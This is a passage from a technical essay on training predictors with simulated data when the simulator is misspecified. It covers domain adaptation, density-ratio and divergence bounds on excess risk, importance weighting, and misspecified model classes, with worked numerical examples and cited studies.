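The repair assumes that θ means the same thing in the simulator and in reality, and that noise centred on zero can describe the discrepancy. O'Callaghan and colleagues also report a pendulum experiment in which the second assumption fails. The simulator omits the friction that makes the real pendulum lose amplitude. Once the data are compressed into summaries, a damped swing looks like an undamped swing with a smaller amplitude. With the fitted noise, the error was 0.21 to 0.22, against 0.22 for the plain network, and all six methods in the comparison remained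 badly overconfident. The problem is the same as in the offset example. The method adjusts the simulator until its distribution of observations matches the real one, but the two already looked alike, so there was little to adjust.

Another approach is to train the network to use only features that look the same in simulated and real data. The training loss penalizes differences between the two sets of features, so the real data need no labels. In *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025) tested this approach under several kinds of misspecification and found that it helps with noise and other effects missing from the simulator, but can fail when the prior is wrong.

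They explain the failure as a loss of information. Ignoring unusual features in real observations helps when an unmodelled disturbance causes them. But when unusual values of θ cause them, those features are the evidence that could have moved the estimates away from the prior. As the penalty increases, the estimates move towards the prior. The method therefore assumes that real and simulated inputs differ because of how the data arise, and that the real parameters follow the prior.

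O'Callaghan and colleagues' results are consistent with that explanation. In one test, a network trained on stars typical of the Milky Way inferred the properties of metal-poor stars in a stellar stream. The simulator's physics was correct and only the prior was wrong. Feature matching raised the error from 1.58 to 2.63. The learned error model gave 1.45 or 1.59, depending on the version, so it did little for accuracy, but it removed most of the overconfidence. In the epidemic task, where the error was in the reporting, feature matching didn't help (0.71 against 0.67).

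### Repairs that use labelled real data

Real observations with known parameters supply the information missing from the offset example. *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (Senouf, Wehenkel et al., 2025) describes and extends RoPE, a two-step method that uses them. RoPE first runs the simulator at each known θ and trains an encoder to give the real observation the same features as its simulated counterpart. In the offset example, the encoder would learn that a real reading of 5 corresponds to a simulated reading of about 7, and the network would then correctly estimate θ as 5. This correspondence is uncertain because the labelled set is small, so RoPE also matches a batch of new real observations to fresh simulations, keeping the total distance between their features low. For each observation, it then averages the posteriors of the matched simulations.

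A practical drawback is that the answer for one patient or star depends on which others are in the batch. Senouf and colleagues' version trains a network to do the matching in advance, so it can handle a single new observation, but it also needs a large set of unlabelled real observations in addition to the labelled ones. On their benchmarks, it was at least as accurate as RoPE.

Both versions assume that the real observation contains no further information about θ once its simulated counterpart is known. This is false if, for instance, the simulator ignores a parameter that the real data depend on. Ruhlmann and colleagues propose a method without this assumption. It learns one correction that maps real observations to simulated ones, and a second that moves the resulting parameter estimates towards the known values.

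They tested the assumption on an artificial problem where they could control how strongly the real data depended directly on θ. With 1,000 labelled pairs, they used a classifier to distinguish true parameter values from estimated ones, so an accuracy of 0.5 means a perfect repair. With no direct dependence, the classifier's accuracy was 0.58 for the full method and 0.61 for a version with only the first correction. At the strongest dependence, the accuracies were 0.55 and 0.71, respectively.

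Ruhlmann and colleagues also tested on real equipment, including a wind tunnel where the task was to infer the angle of a hatch from 50 pressure measurements. Their method's estimates improved as the number of labelled pairs rose from 10 to 1,000, and its advantage over the alternatives was largest with few pairs. Even at 1,000 pairs, no method's uncertainty ranges in the wind tunnel were fully reliable. The correction also depends on calibration pairs that represent the cases the network will later be used on. In separate tests with a wrong prior, more labelled pairs improved their method's results but not RoPE's.

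A few hundred labelled pairs do not guarantee an improvement. *MA-SBI* (2026) re-implemented RoPE from its published description, because RoPE's code was not public, and gave it 500 labelled pairs on a standard benchmark. The re-implementation was less accurate than the uncorrected network, and increasing the number of test observations from 12 to 200 recovered only part of the difference. A re-implementation on one benchmark is limited evidence against the method, but it shows that a repair can reduce accuracy more than the fault it was meant to fix.

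### Changing the inputs alone

Some methods change which simulations the network trains on. Kelly, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, give more weight to simulations whose summaries are close to those of the real observation. Without this weighting, broad priors can fill the training set with useless examples. In one detailed model of a brain cell that they cite, 99.98 percent of simulations drawn from the prior had undefined features.

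Weights that depend only on the inputs change Q_X but not Q(θ | x). They can help an imperfect network by concentrating its training on the inputs that matter, but they don't change f*_Q or its error from conditional shift at any input that keeps some weight. Kelly and colleagues therefore combine the weighting with an error model for the summaries. The model allows for a small error in every summary and a large one in some, and assumes that the rest are accurate enough to identify θ.

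## Bounds from density ratios

Covariate shift causes no excess risk for a perfect learner, as long as the simulator can produce every real input. An actual network makes some mistakes, and a mistake on an input that is five times as common in reality as in simulation adds five times as much to the real risk as to the simulated risk. That factor is the density ratio, w(x) = p(x)/q(x). If the ratio is limited, the real excess risk can be bounded by a multiple of the simulated excess risk, whereas the total variation bound adds a penalty to the simulated excess risk.

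### Multiplying instead of adding

Assume pure covariate shift, so that f*_P and f*_Q are the same predictor, f*. For a trained predictor f, let e(x) be its expected loss at input x minus the expected loss of f* there. No prediction at x beats f*(x), so e(x) is never negative. The excess risk of f is the average of e(x), taken over simulated inputs for Q and over real inputs for P. If w(x) never exceeds B, then

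R_P(f) − R_P(f*) = E_P[e(x)] = E_Q[w(x)·e(x)] ≤ B·E_Q[e(x)] = B·[R_Q(f) − R_Q(f*)].

The bound goes to zero as the simulated excess risk does. It doesn't contain L, so it also holds for squared error without a cap. But the simulated excess risk includes the approximation error, and B multiplies that error too.

The argument fails under conditional shift. In the one-input example where the total variation bound was nearly exact, no outcome was more than about 1.2 times as probable in reality as in simulation. The trained predictor's excess risk still rose from zero in simulation to 0.2 in reality, so no multiple of the simulated excess risk can bound the real one.

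Suppose simulated inputs are uniform over some region and real inputs are uniform over one fifth of it. The real distribution gives that fifth probability 1 and the simulated one gives it 0.2, so TV is 0.8. The penalty 2L·TV is then 1.6L, and the bound is vacuous. The density ratio is 5 inside the fifth and 0 outside, so B = 5. If the excess risk on simulated data is 0.01, the excess risk on real data is therefore at most 0.05, and it equals 0.05 if all the mistakes fall inside the fifth. If further training lowers the simulated excess risk to 0.001, the bound falls to 0.005.

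The comparison makes total variation look slightly worse than it should. Under pure covariate shift, e(x) is a single quantity between 0 and L, so the basic inequality applies to it directly and the penalty is only L·TV. With L = 1, the bound in the example becomes 0.81, which is below 1 but hardly useful.

The additive bound can also be smaller than the multiplicative one. Suppose that one kind of input makes up 1 percent of real cases and 0.01 percent of simulated ones, and that all other inputs occur in the right proportions. Then B is 100 and TV is about 0.01. With L = 1 and a simulated excess risk of 0.01, the multiplicative bound is 1 and the additive bound is 0.02. The multiplicative bound is smaller only when the simulated excess risk is below 0.0001, the probability of the rare inputs in simulation. Above that level, the network could be wrong on every rare input.

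Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) point out in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* that multiplying the training risk by B also multiplies its sampling error. They built an X-ray task in which about 9 percent of the training images came from the dataset that supplied all the test images. An image from that dataset was therefore about 11 times as probable in testing as in training, so B was about 11. The sampling error is hard to reduce with real images, but a simulator's user can reduce it by running more simulations. The last sampling term of the finite-sample bound, multiplied by 11, is about 0.09 at a million examples and 0.009 at a hundred million.

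In the worst case, training on n simulated examples reduces error only as much as training on n/B real ones. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2022) proves this for kernel regression, which fits smooth functions under squared error. When a model with D free coefficients is trained on n simulated examples with noise variance σ², its excess risk on real data is at most a constant times σ²·B·D·log(n)/n. The paper also constructs a case in which no method can do better than a constant times σ²·B·D/n. Without covariate shift, the same expression holds with B = 1.

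The choice of training method matters more under covariate shift than without it. The method that achieves Ma and colleagues' rate penalizes complicated functions, and the best penalty gets weaker as B increases. A common alternative, which picks the best-fitting function within a fixed limit on complexity, is equally good when B = 1. But if B grows like n^(2/3), the alternative's worst-case error on real data stays above a positive constant, even when the true function satisfies the limit. The penalized method's error still goes to zero, roughly like n^(−2/9).

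### Using an average of the ratio

B depends on the single worst input, and for many pairs of distributions it is infinite. Hölder's inequality replaces it with an average. For any s > 1, and t chosen so that 1/s + 1/t = 1,

E_Q[w·e] ≤ (E_Q[w^s])^(1/s) · (E_Q[e^t])^(1/t).

Since e is at most L, e^t is at most L^(t−1)·e. Substituting this gives

R_P(f) − R_P(f*) ≤ (E_Q[w^s])^(1/s) · L^(1/s) · [R_Q(f) − R_Q(f*)]^(1/t).

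As s grows, this approaches the multiplicative bound. For s = 2, the average of w² over simulated inputs equals 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of P from Q, so

R_P(f) − R_P(f*) ≤ √((1 + χ²)·L·[R_Q(f) − R_Q(f*)]).

In *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) prove the same inequality for the risk of a predictor when one fixed function determines the labels. They also show that the inequality is nearly tight. For any classifier with error rate ε in simulation, moving real probability towards exactly the inputs it gets wrong produces a real error rate of √(χ²·ε) when s = 2, while the upper bound is √((1 + χ²)·ε).

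The price of using an average is the square root. In the one-fifth example, 1 + χ² is also 5, and a simulated excess risk of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.22 instead of 0.05. The chi-squared bound is also poor for very small shifts. If P and Q are identical, it turns 0.01 into 0.1. Applying the same argument to w − 1 instead of w repairs this and gives

R_P(f) − R_P(f*) ≤ ε + √(χ²·L·ε),

where ε is now the simulated excess risk.

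Suppose the simulated inputs follow N(0,1) and the real ones follow N(1,1). The density ratio is exp(x − ½), which has no maximum, so B is infinite. The ratio's average over real inputs equals the average of its square over simulated inputs, which is 1 + χ² = e ≈ 2.72. TV is 0.38. Because the ratio increases with x, the network with the highest real excess risk for a given simulated excess risk is one that makes all its mistakes on inputs above some threshold. The last column of the table shows the real excess risk of that network, with L = 1.

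| Simulated excess risk | TV bound | Chi-squared bound | Hölder bound, best s | Largest possible real excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.092 |
| 0.001 | 0.38 | 0.052 | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| 0.0001 | 0.38 | 0.016 | 0.0044 | 0.0033 |

Even with the smaller penalty, L·TV, the TV bound barely falls as training improves. The best s for the Hölder bound is about 3 in the first row and 4.3 in the last. With the best s in each row, that bound is always less than 1.4 times the true worst case.

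### Many measurements, and real inputs that are too spread out

Many small errors also weaken bounds from density ratios. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) shows that ln(1 + χ²) belongs to a family of divergences that add up across independent measurements, so the factor 1 + χ² multiplies. For the sensor whose simulated readings are each off by 0.1 standard deviations, this factor is exp(n/100) for n readings.

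At 182 readings, where the penalty 2L·TV reaches L, 1 + χ² is only 6.2. With L = 1, a simulated excess risk of 0.001 bounds the real excess risk by 0.08. At 1,000 readings, 1 + χ² is about 22,000, and the bound is vacuous unless the simulated excess risk is below 0.00005. A tighter inequality would not help much there, because a network with a simulated excess risk of 0.001 could have a real excess risk of 0.53.

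A finite B is an even stronger assumption in high dimensions. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, study the equivalent condition for treated and untreated groups. They show that if the density ratio stays within fixed limits as the number of measurements grows, the difference between the groups' means, averaged over the measurements, must shrink towards zero unless the measurements are strongly correlated. Their inequality also implies that if 1,000 simulated readings are uncorrelated with variance 1, and each mean differs from the real one by 0.1, B is at least 11. If the readings are independent in both simulation and reality, B is the product of 1,000 separate maximum ratios, each at least 1.01, so it is at least about 21,000. For Gaussian readings with the same variances in simulation and reality, B is infinite.

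The ratio is not symmetric, so a simulator with too much spread affects the bounds differently from one with too little. If both distributions are normal with the same mean, and the standard deviation is 1 for real inputs and 2 for simulated ones, the ratio never exceeds 2. If the standard deviations are swapped, real inputs often fall in the tails, where simulated ones almost never do, and both B and χ² are infinite. By van Erven and Harremoës's formula for normal distributions, χ² is finite only if the real variance is less than twice the simulated one. Ma and colleagues give a milder example, with a real variance of 1 and a simulated variance of 0.9, where B is still infinite but 1 + χ² is only about 1.006.

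Some guarantees can still hold when χ² is infinite. When the real standard deviation is 2 and the simulated one is 1, E_Q[w^s] is finite for s below 4/3. The exponent 1/t in the Hölder bound is then less than ¼, so dividing the simulated excess risk by 16 reduces the bound by less than half.

### Adding conditional shift

When the simulator also gets the targets wrong, the multiplicative bound can be combined with the earlier argument for a perfect learner. Let e_Q(x) be the excess loss of f at x when targets follow the simulated distribution, and let TV_x again be the distance between the real and simulated distributions of y at x. Applying the three-step proof of the basic bound at one input shows that the real excess loss of f at x is at most e_Q(x) + 2L·TV_x. Averaging over real inputs gives

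R_P(f) − R_P(f*_P) ≤ E_P[e_Q(x)] + 2L·E_P[TV_x].

The first term on the right is an average of a non-negative quantity over real inputs, so it is at most B times the average over simulated inputs. Therefore

R_P(f) − R_P(f*_P) ≤ B·[R_Q(f) − R_Q(f*_Q)] + 2L·E_P[TV_x].

This combined bound is derived from the preceding steps, not quoted from a published theorem. Mansour and colleagues prove a related bound whose second term is the average loss between the real and simulated labelling functions, also measured on real inputs.

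With L = 1, B = 5, a simulated excess risk of 0.01 and an average TV_x of 0.02, the combined bound is 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09. More training can reduce only the 0.05. The 0.04 assumes that TV_x was averaged over real inputs. If an expert checked the targets only on typical simulated inputs and found an average TV_x of 0.02, the average over real inputs could be five times as large, which would raise the bound to 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25.

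### The rate-transfer theorem

Odunlami and colleagues use density ratios to extend their bound for matched distributions, a constant times √(ε_F + r_N), to two-label classifiers that are trained on synthetic data with the logarithmic loss and used on real data. Their rate-transfer theorem assumes covariate shift and has two cases:

- If w has a finite maximum, the same bound holds for the excess error rate on real data, with a constant that depends on that maximum.
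- If only the average of w^s is finite, for some s > 1, the excess error rate is at most a constant times (ε_F + r_N)^(1/(2t)), with 1/s + 1/t = 1.

The proof applies the multiplicative or Hölder bound to the logarithmic loss. The excess loss at an input x is the KL divergence between the true label probabilities and the network's, and the excess error rate is at most the square root of twice the average KL. With the multiplicative bound, B is therefore under the square root, so B = 5 raises the bound on the excess error rate by a factor of about 2.2. Applying the multiplicative bound directly to the error rate would raise it by a factor of 5.

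The second case gives a much weaker bound. For s = 2, the square root becomes a fourth root. Because r_N shrinks like 1/√N, halving the bound when the approximation floor ε_F is zero takes 256 times as many synthetic examples, compared with 16 times in the first case. If the floor is 0.01, then ignoring constants, the bound cannot fall below 0.1 in the first case or 0.32 in the second.

Odunlami and colleagues tested the first case on points in a plane. Synthetic points were uniform on a disk, and real points were uniform on a ring inside it, so the density ratio was the area of the disk divided by the area of the ring. The probability of label 1 depended only on a point's height, and the rule was the same in both datasets. They trained small networks on either real or synthetic points, with 100 random seeds for each kind of data, and tested every network on real points.

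The median error fell at a similar rate for both kinds of training data, perhaps slightly faster for real data. At small sample sizes, results from synthetic training varied much more between seeds, which Odunlami and colleagues attribute to the few synthetic points that landed on the ring. They recommend generating many more synthetic examples than one would collect from real data.

The result agrees with the theorem, but the task was easy. The best classifier separates the labels with a horizontal line, so synthetic points in the middle of the disk also help to locate where that line crosses the ring. Ma and colleagues' worst case, where a simulated example is worth only 1/B of a real one, requires a function whose values on real inputs are hard to infer from its values elsewhere.

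### The simulator must cover everything reality produces

All these bounds require that any set of inputs with positive probability in reality also has positive probability in simulation. If the simulator never produces some real inputs, the density ratio is infinite on those inputs, which makes B, χ² and the average of w^s for every s above 1 infinite too. Odunlami and colleagues concede that one can hardly verify this requirement in realistic settings.

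If the simulator misses only a small share u of real inputs, the combined bound still holds with two changes: L·u is added, as for a perfect learner, and B becomes the largest ratio among the covered inputs. Breitholtz and Johansson evaluate an earlier bound by Germain and colleagues that has a similar extra term. If the real and simulated inputs do not overlap at all, u is 1, and a useful bound needs a divergence that accounts for the distance between inputs.

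An estimate from simulated samples alone can miss a gap in the simulator's coverage. Van Erven and Harremoës give an example in which reality produces two outcomes with equal probability and the simulator produces only the first. The density ratio w is ½ on that outcome, so averaging w² over simulated samples gives ¼, although the true value of 1 + χ² is infinite. The error is obvious here because 1 + χ² can never be below 1, but with a smaller gap and some shift elsewhere, the same calculation could give a plausible number such as 1.5. The average of w over simulated inputs is a better check. It equals the share of real inputs that the simulator covers, which is ½ in this example, but the check works only if w is known accurately.

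## When no predictor in the class is right

Under pure covariate shift, the Bayes-optimal predictor f* is the same for simulated and real inputs, but the hypothesis class may not contain it. If it doesn't, training reduces errors on common inputs even when this increases errors on rare ones, so the best predictor in the class depends on the input distribution.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

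Suppose y = x² exactly, the class contains only straight lines, and simulated inputs are uniform on [0,1]. The slope of the least-squares line is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. Both are 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line passes through the average point (1/2, 1/3), so its equation is y = x − 1/6, and its average squared error is 1/180.

If real inputs are uniform on [1,2], the same calculation gives the line 3x − 13/6, again with an error of 1/180. Straight lines suit the real task as well as the simulated one, but training on simulated data finds the wrong line. The two lines differ by 2x − 2, and the average of (2x − 2)² over [1,2] is 4/3. The simulation-trained line therefore has a real error of 4/3 + 1/180, or about 1.34, which is 241 times the error of the best line. (The two parts add because the residuals of a least-squares line are uncorrelated with every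 straight line.)

No amount of simulated data helps, because more data only brings the fitted line closer to x − 1/6. Tests on held-out simulations don't reveal the problem either, because the error on them is just 0.006.

A simulator that covers the real inputs reduces this error but does not remove it. With simulated inputs uniform on [0,2], the line that fits them best is 2x − 2/3, and its error is 4/45, or 0.089, on both simulated and real inputs. Although the density ratio never exceeds 2 and the two errors are equal, another line in the class would have one sixteenth of that error on real inputs.

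### Weighting the simulated examples

Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed the standard remedy, importance weighting, in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training example by the density ratio w(x). Under covariate shift, this makes the expected loss over simulated data equal the expected loss over real data, as in the derivation of the multiplicative bound. With enough simulated data, minimising the weighted loss finds the best predictor in the class for real inputs. When simulated inputs cover [0,2], the weight is 2 on [1,2] and 0 elsewhere, and the weighted fit converges to 3x − 13/6. The method fails if simulated inputs cover only [0,1], because there are no examples in [1,2] to weight.

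The price is variance, which for the weights equals χ². Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, prove that if w never exceeds B and the class has |F| members, then with probability at least 1 − δ every f in the class satisfies

R_P(f) ≤ weighted average loss + 2BL·log(|F|/δ)/(3N) + L·√(2(1 + χ²)·log(|F|/δ)/N).

For large N the last term dominates, so weighting reduces the effective number of simulations by a factor of about 1 + χ². For the simulator with small errors in 1,000 sensor readings, 1 + χ² was about 22,000, so a million weighted simulations would be worth about 45 unweighted ones. A sharper proof could not remove this dependence, because if the class includes a predictor that is always wrong, then with at least a small fixed probability the weighted average for some predictor differs from its true risk by at least L·√(χ²/4N).

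When B is infinite but χ² is finite, Cortes and colleagues still prove a bound that shrinks like N^(−3/8) instead of N^(−1/2). When χ² is infinite too, a few examples can determine the fit. If the inputs have a standard deviation of 1 in simulation and 10 in reality, the largest weight among N examples grows roughly like N^0.99.

One experiment demonstrated the effect on a two-dimensional classification task with inputs in Gaussian clusters. When the standard deviation of the training clusters was 0.3 times that of the test clusters, weighted training still had an error near 50 percent with 5,000 examples. When the ratio was 0.75, the error fell quickly. The variance of the weights is finite only when this ratio is above about 0.71.

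Someone with a simulator can also avoid weights by discarding some of the simulations. If each one is kept with probability w(x)/B, where B is an upper bound on w, the inputs that remain follow the real distribution. Cortes and colleagues call this wasteful, because it takes B draws on average to obtain one usable example. That matters less when draws are quick to generate, but w must be bounded and, as with weighting, it must be known.

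### When weighting is unnecessary

If the class contains f*, the same predictor is best for both input distributions, and weighting only adds variance. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that the unweighted method is then close to the best possible. Their result applies to classes of models with d parameters for the probability of y given x, where the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

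The result uses two Fisher information matrices. Each is the average matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, taken at the true parameters. The matrix I_Q averages over simulated inputs, and its inverse divided by N approximates the covariance of the errors in the fitted parameters. The matrix I_P averages over real inputs and measures how much such errors increase the real risk. For large enough N, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

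R_P(f̂) − R_P(f*) ≤ c·Tr(I_P·I_Q⁻¹)·log(d/δ)/N.

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and c is a constant. Ge and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee an expected excess risk below Tr(I_P·I_Q⁻¹)/(50N) for every true parameter in a neighbourhood. Apart from constants and the logarithm, unweighted maximum likelihood therefore achieves the lowest possible worst-case expected excess risk, which makes it minimax optimal.

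Neither result requires a bounded density ratio. Suppose the true relation is a straight line plus noise of variance 1, with simulated inputs on [0,1] and real ones on [1,2]. For the intercept and slope, each information matrix has rows (1, E[x]) and (E[x], E[x²]), so

I_Q = [1, 1/2; 1/2, 1/3],  I_P = [1, 3/2; 3/2, 7/3],  Tr(I_P·I_Q⁻¹) = 14.

Without a shift the trace would be 2. Extrapolating to a range the simulator never reaches therefore takes only seven times as much data for the same accuracy, even though TV is 1 and B is infinite. When the true function was x², no amount of data was enough to reach that accuracy.

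The contrast is larger in the sensor example. If the target is a linear function of the 1,000 readings plus noise, Ge and colleagues' formula gives a trace of 1,010, compared with 1,000 for a perfect simulator. Shifting every mean by 0.1 therefore raises the error by only about 1 percent. Their guarantee holds only for large samples, here at least about 140,000 times a constant and a logarithmic factor, but a simulator can supply that many examples.

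For a class without f*, Ge and colleagues give a similar bound for the weighted method, measured against the best predictor in the class and assuming that w is bounded. The trace becomes Tr(G·H⁻¹), where H is the average second-derivative matrix of the loss over real data at the best real parameters, and G is the average over simulated data of w² times the loss gradient times its transpose. In the sensor example this trace would be about 22 million, but the weights there are unbounded, so only the large-sample variance formula applies, not the bound. They prove the weighted method optimal only for specially constructed distributions and classes, a much weaker result than the one for the unweighted method.

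### Between full weights and none

Whether to weight the examples depends on the sample size as well as on the class. Suppose the simulated inputs are on [0,2], the real inputs are on [1,2], and the noise has variance 1. Random sampling gives an unweighted line an error of about 2/N and a weighted line about 4/N, because weighting discards half the examples. If the truth is x², the unweighted line also has an error of 1/12 relative to the best line, which more data doesn't reduce, so weighting is more accurate after roughly 24 examples. If the truth is 0.01x², this extra error is 10,000 times smaller, and weighting is more accurate only after about 240,000 examples.

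Shimodaira found the same pattern in general. For large samples, density-ratio weights are optimal when no predictor in the class is right, and equal weights are optimal when one is. For moderate samples, the best weights lie in between. Raising w to a power between 0 and 1 gives such intermediate weights. As *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) explains, a smaller power makes the fit more stable but corrects less of the bias.

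Another is to cap the largest weights. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) proves for kernel regression that a cap that rises with N at the right rate achieves nearly the best convergence rate possible without shift, even if w is unbounded. In Cortes and colleagues' classification task, however, capping made no difference until it affected the largest 1 percent of weights, and then it made the results worse. Replacing each weight with the average of its quantile group worked better than using the original weights. The capping result does not contradict the theorem, since it comes from a fixed cap on one artificial task, but it shows that large weights can carry information the fit needs.

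Much of the variance may come from differences unrelated to the target. If the target depends only on the first of the 1,000 sensor readings, weights based on that reading alone give 1 + χ² = 1.01 instead of 22,000. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea when nobody knows which features matter. The method learns a small set of features from labelled training data, estimates their density ratio, and fits a weighted classifier to them. In experiments on six synthetic and real datasets, it had the highest average accuracy of four variants. The method works as intended only if the features keep everything in the input that helps to predict the target. Otherwise, the same feature values can have different target distributions in the two datasets, so covariate shift in the input becomes conditional shift in the features.

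The density ratio usually has to be estimated, from simulated inputs and unlabelled real ones. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, warn that errors in this estimate bias the fitted predictor. Their remedy adds a flexible pilot predictor g, trained separately, and minimises

average over real inputs of (g − f)² + weighted average over simulated examples of [(y − f)² − (g − f)²].

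Wrong weights do no harm if g equals f*, because the expected value of the second average then does not depend on f. If the weights are right, the two terms containing g cancel on average, so a wrong g does no harm either. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2026) proves, for classes that contain f*, that the main bias term is proportional to the product of the two errors. If each error is 0.1, the product is 0.01, whereas the bound for ordinary weighting includes the full 0.1 error in the weights. With unlimited simulations, g could be a large network, and the correction would then be useful mainly to someone who needs a small or interpretable final predictor, since anyone else could use g itself.

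### Flexible classes

Kernel regression covers everything from straight lines to classes that can approximate any continuous function. Gogolashvili and colleagues bound the distance between the fitted predictor and the class's best approximation to f* on real inputs. Their bound is the sum of a term that shrinks with N and a permanent term. The permanent term is the distance between the best approximation on real inputs and the best approximation under the input distribution implied by the weights. Equal weights imply the simulated distribution, and in the straight-line example they give a permanent term of √(4/3). With the correct weights the permanent term is zero, although the fitted predictor still has the approximation error of the class. With equal weights it is zero if the class contains f* or can approximate it as closely as desired on real inputs.

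A class of the latter kind may not contain f*, but its predictors can approximate f* arbitrarily well. Liu and Guo (2025), in *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression*, show how quickly weighted kernel methods learn a function rougher than any in the class. In one setting their theorem covers, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as much data when f* is just smooth enough to belong to the class and about 3.6 times as much when it is somewhat rougher. This difference is modest for someone who can generate more examples.

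Equal weights are not always optimal in such flexible classes, even when the class contains f*. Ma and colleagues' results on kernel regression, described earlier, show that unweighted training also needs a suitable penalty on complicated functions. Ge and colleagues' theorem does not settle the question for neural networks, because it assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that the information matrix is invertible. A large network usually violates both assumptions, since many settings of its parameters give the same predictions.

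Experiments suggest that importance weights matter less for large networks. Gogolashvili and colleagues cite work by Byrd and Lipton, who weighted examples by class and found that the weights' effect faded once the network had separated the positive and negative training examples. A network that fits every example has little loss left to reweight. This explanation may not apply to networks that train continually on new simulations, which they have no chance to memorise.

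### A class that is nearly right everywhere

Training can miss a predictor that is close to f* at every input, even when the class contains one. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, assume that some predictor in the class is within ε of f* at every input, so its squared error is at most ε² under any input distribution. They prove that even with infinite simulated data, least squares can choose a predictor whose real error is arbitrarily close to B·ε².

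Their construction needs only two predictors. Suppose that 1 percent of simulated inputs and all real inputs fall in a region A, so B = 100. One predictor is wrong by 0.05 everywhere, so its mean squared error is 0.0025 under both distributions. The other is exact outside A and wrong by just under 0.5 inside it. Its mean squared error on simulated data is just under 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, so least squares chooses it, but its error on real data is almost 0.25.

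Importance weighting would choose the better predictor, but it requires knowledge of the real inputs. Amortila and colleagues propose an alternative, disagreement-based regression, that does not require this knowledge. It compares each candidate f with every other predictor g in the class, using only the inputs on which their predictions differ by at least 3ε, and picks the f that does best in its worst comparison. In the example, the two predictors differ by only 0.05 outside A, which is below the threshold of 0.15. The comparison therefore excludes the inputs on which the bad predictor is exact, and the bad predictor loses on the inputs inside A.

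In general, the method's real error is at most 17ε² plus a sampling term of order B·log(|F|)/N. B now multiplies only the sampling term, which more simulation can reduce, and not the ε² term, which remains however much data is simulated. That suits a simulator's user, but because of the factor of 17, the guarantee improves on B·ε² only when B is above 17. The larger obstacle is that the method does not appear to be computationally tractable for large classes.

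The guarantee also depends on the class containing a predictor that is close to correct at every input. If we know only that some predictor in the class has a low average error in simulation, the bad predictor could be the only member, and any method that must choose from the class would then have the amplified error. The approximation error in the earlier bounds is an average of this kind.

### Why cheap simulation favours large classes

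A small class may be the better choice with a few hundred real examples, because a large one would fit the noise. But hundreds of millions of simulated examples can keep the estimation error small even for a large class, which has a lower approximation error. As the approximation error approaches zero, the reason for weighting disappears. Enlarging the class is also more practical than weighting for someone preparing for a new pathogen, because it requires no real data and no estimate of the density ratio.

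Using a more flexible class works only where the simulator produces inputs. The table compares the straight line with three more flexible fits on the earlier example, y = x² with simulated inputs on [0,1] and real inputs on [1,2].

| Predictor fitted on [0,1] | Simulated error | Real error |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.006 | 1.34 |
| Quadratic curve | 0 | 0 |
| Many short line segments, the last one extended beyond 1 | almost 0 | 0.20 |
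| Many short line segments, held constant beyond 1 | almost 0 | 2.53 |

The simulated data cannot distinguish the last three, and one of them has a larger error on real inputs than the straight line. The quadratic succeeds because its class happens to contain the true function and little else. Predictors from a class large enough to fit any function on [0,1] can also take any values on [1,2], unless something limits how fast their predictions can change between nearby inputs.

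## Simulators that cover many possible worlds

A predictor can learn only about inputs that its simulator produces, so practitioners widen their simulators. In *Simulation as Supervision*, Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues (2025) train networks on synthetic data from many model structures and parameter ranges, and robotics researchers vary friction and lighting from one simulated episode to the next. Scientists who fit a mechanistic model directly to data often remove mechanisms instead, because a short data series can't determine all the parameters of a complex model. Dudley and Eisenberg argue that a network trained on a wide simulator avoids this problem, since it can learn which mechanisms matter in each case. Widening a simulator to include the real process should therefore improve a good bound, but it barely changes the total variation bound.

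### 1,024 worlds and a distance of almost 1

Suppose a simulator has ten on–off settings and each run uses one of the 1,024 combinations, or worlds, with equal probability. Suppose also that reality behaves exactly like one of these worlds, and that each data series is long enough to identify the world it came from. The series that the real world can produce together have probability 1 in reality and 1/1,024 in simulation. TV is therefore 1 − 1/1,024, or about 0.999, and the penalty 2L·TV is almost 2L.

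In general, let w be the probability that the simulator uses the real process, and let Q′ be the mixture of all its other processes. Then Q = w·P + (1 − w)·Q′, so P − Q = (1 − w)·(P − Q′) and

TV(P,Q) = (1 − w)·TV(P,Q′).

TV is small only if w is close to 1 or the other worlds produce nearly the same data as the real one. Dudley and Eisenberg mistakenly write that TV "remains small" for a simulator with many irrelevant mechanisms because the true process lies within the simulator's support (the range of what it can produce). Being in the support with weight w guarantees only that TV is at most 1 − w.

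They also recommend more diverse mechanisms as a way to reduce TV. This is good advice, but its benefit hardly shows up in TV. If the 1,024 worlds already include the real one, adding another 1,024 raises TV from 0.9990 to 0.9995. If the real world was missing, adding it lowers TV only from 1 to about 0.999.

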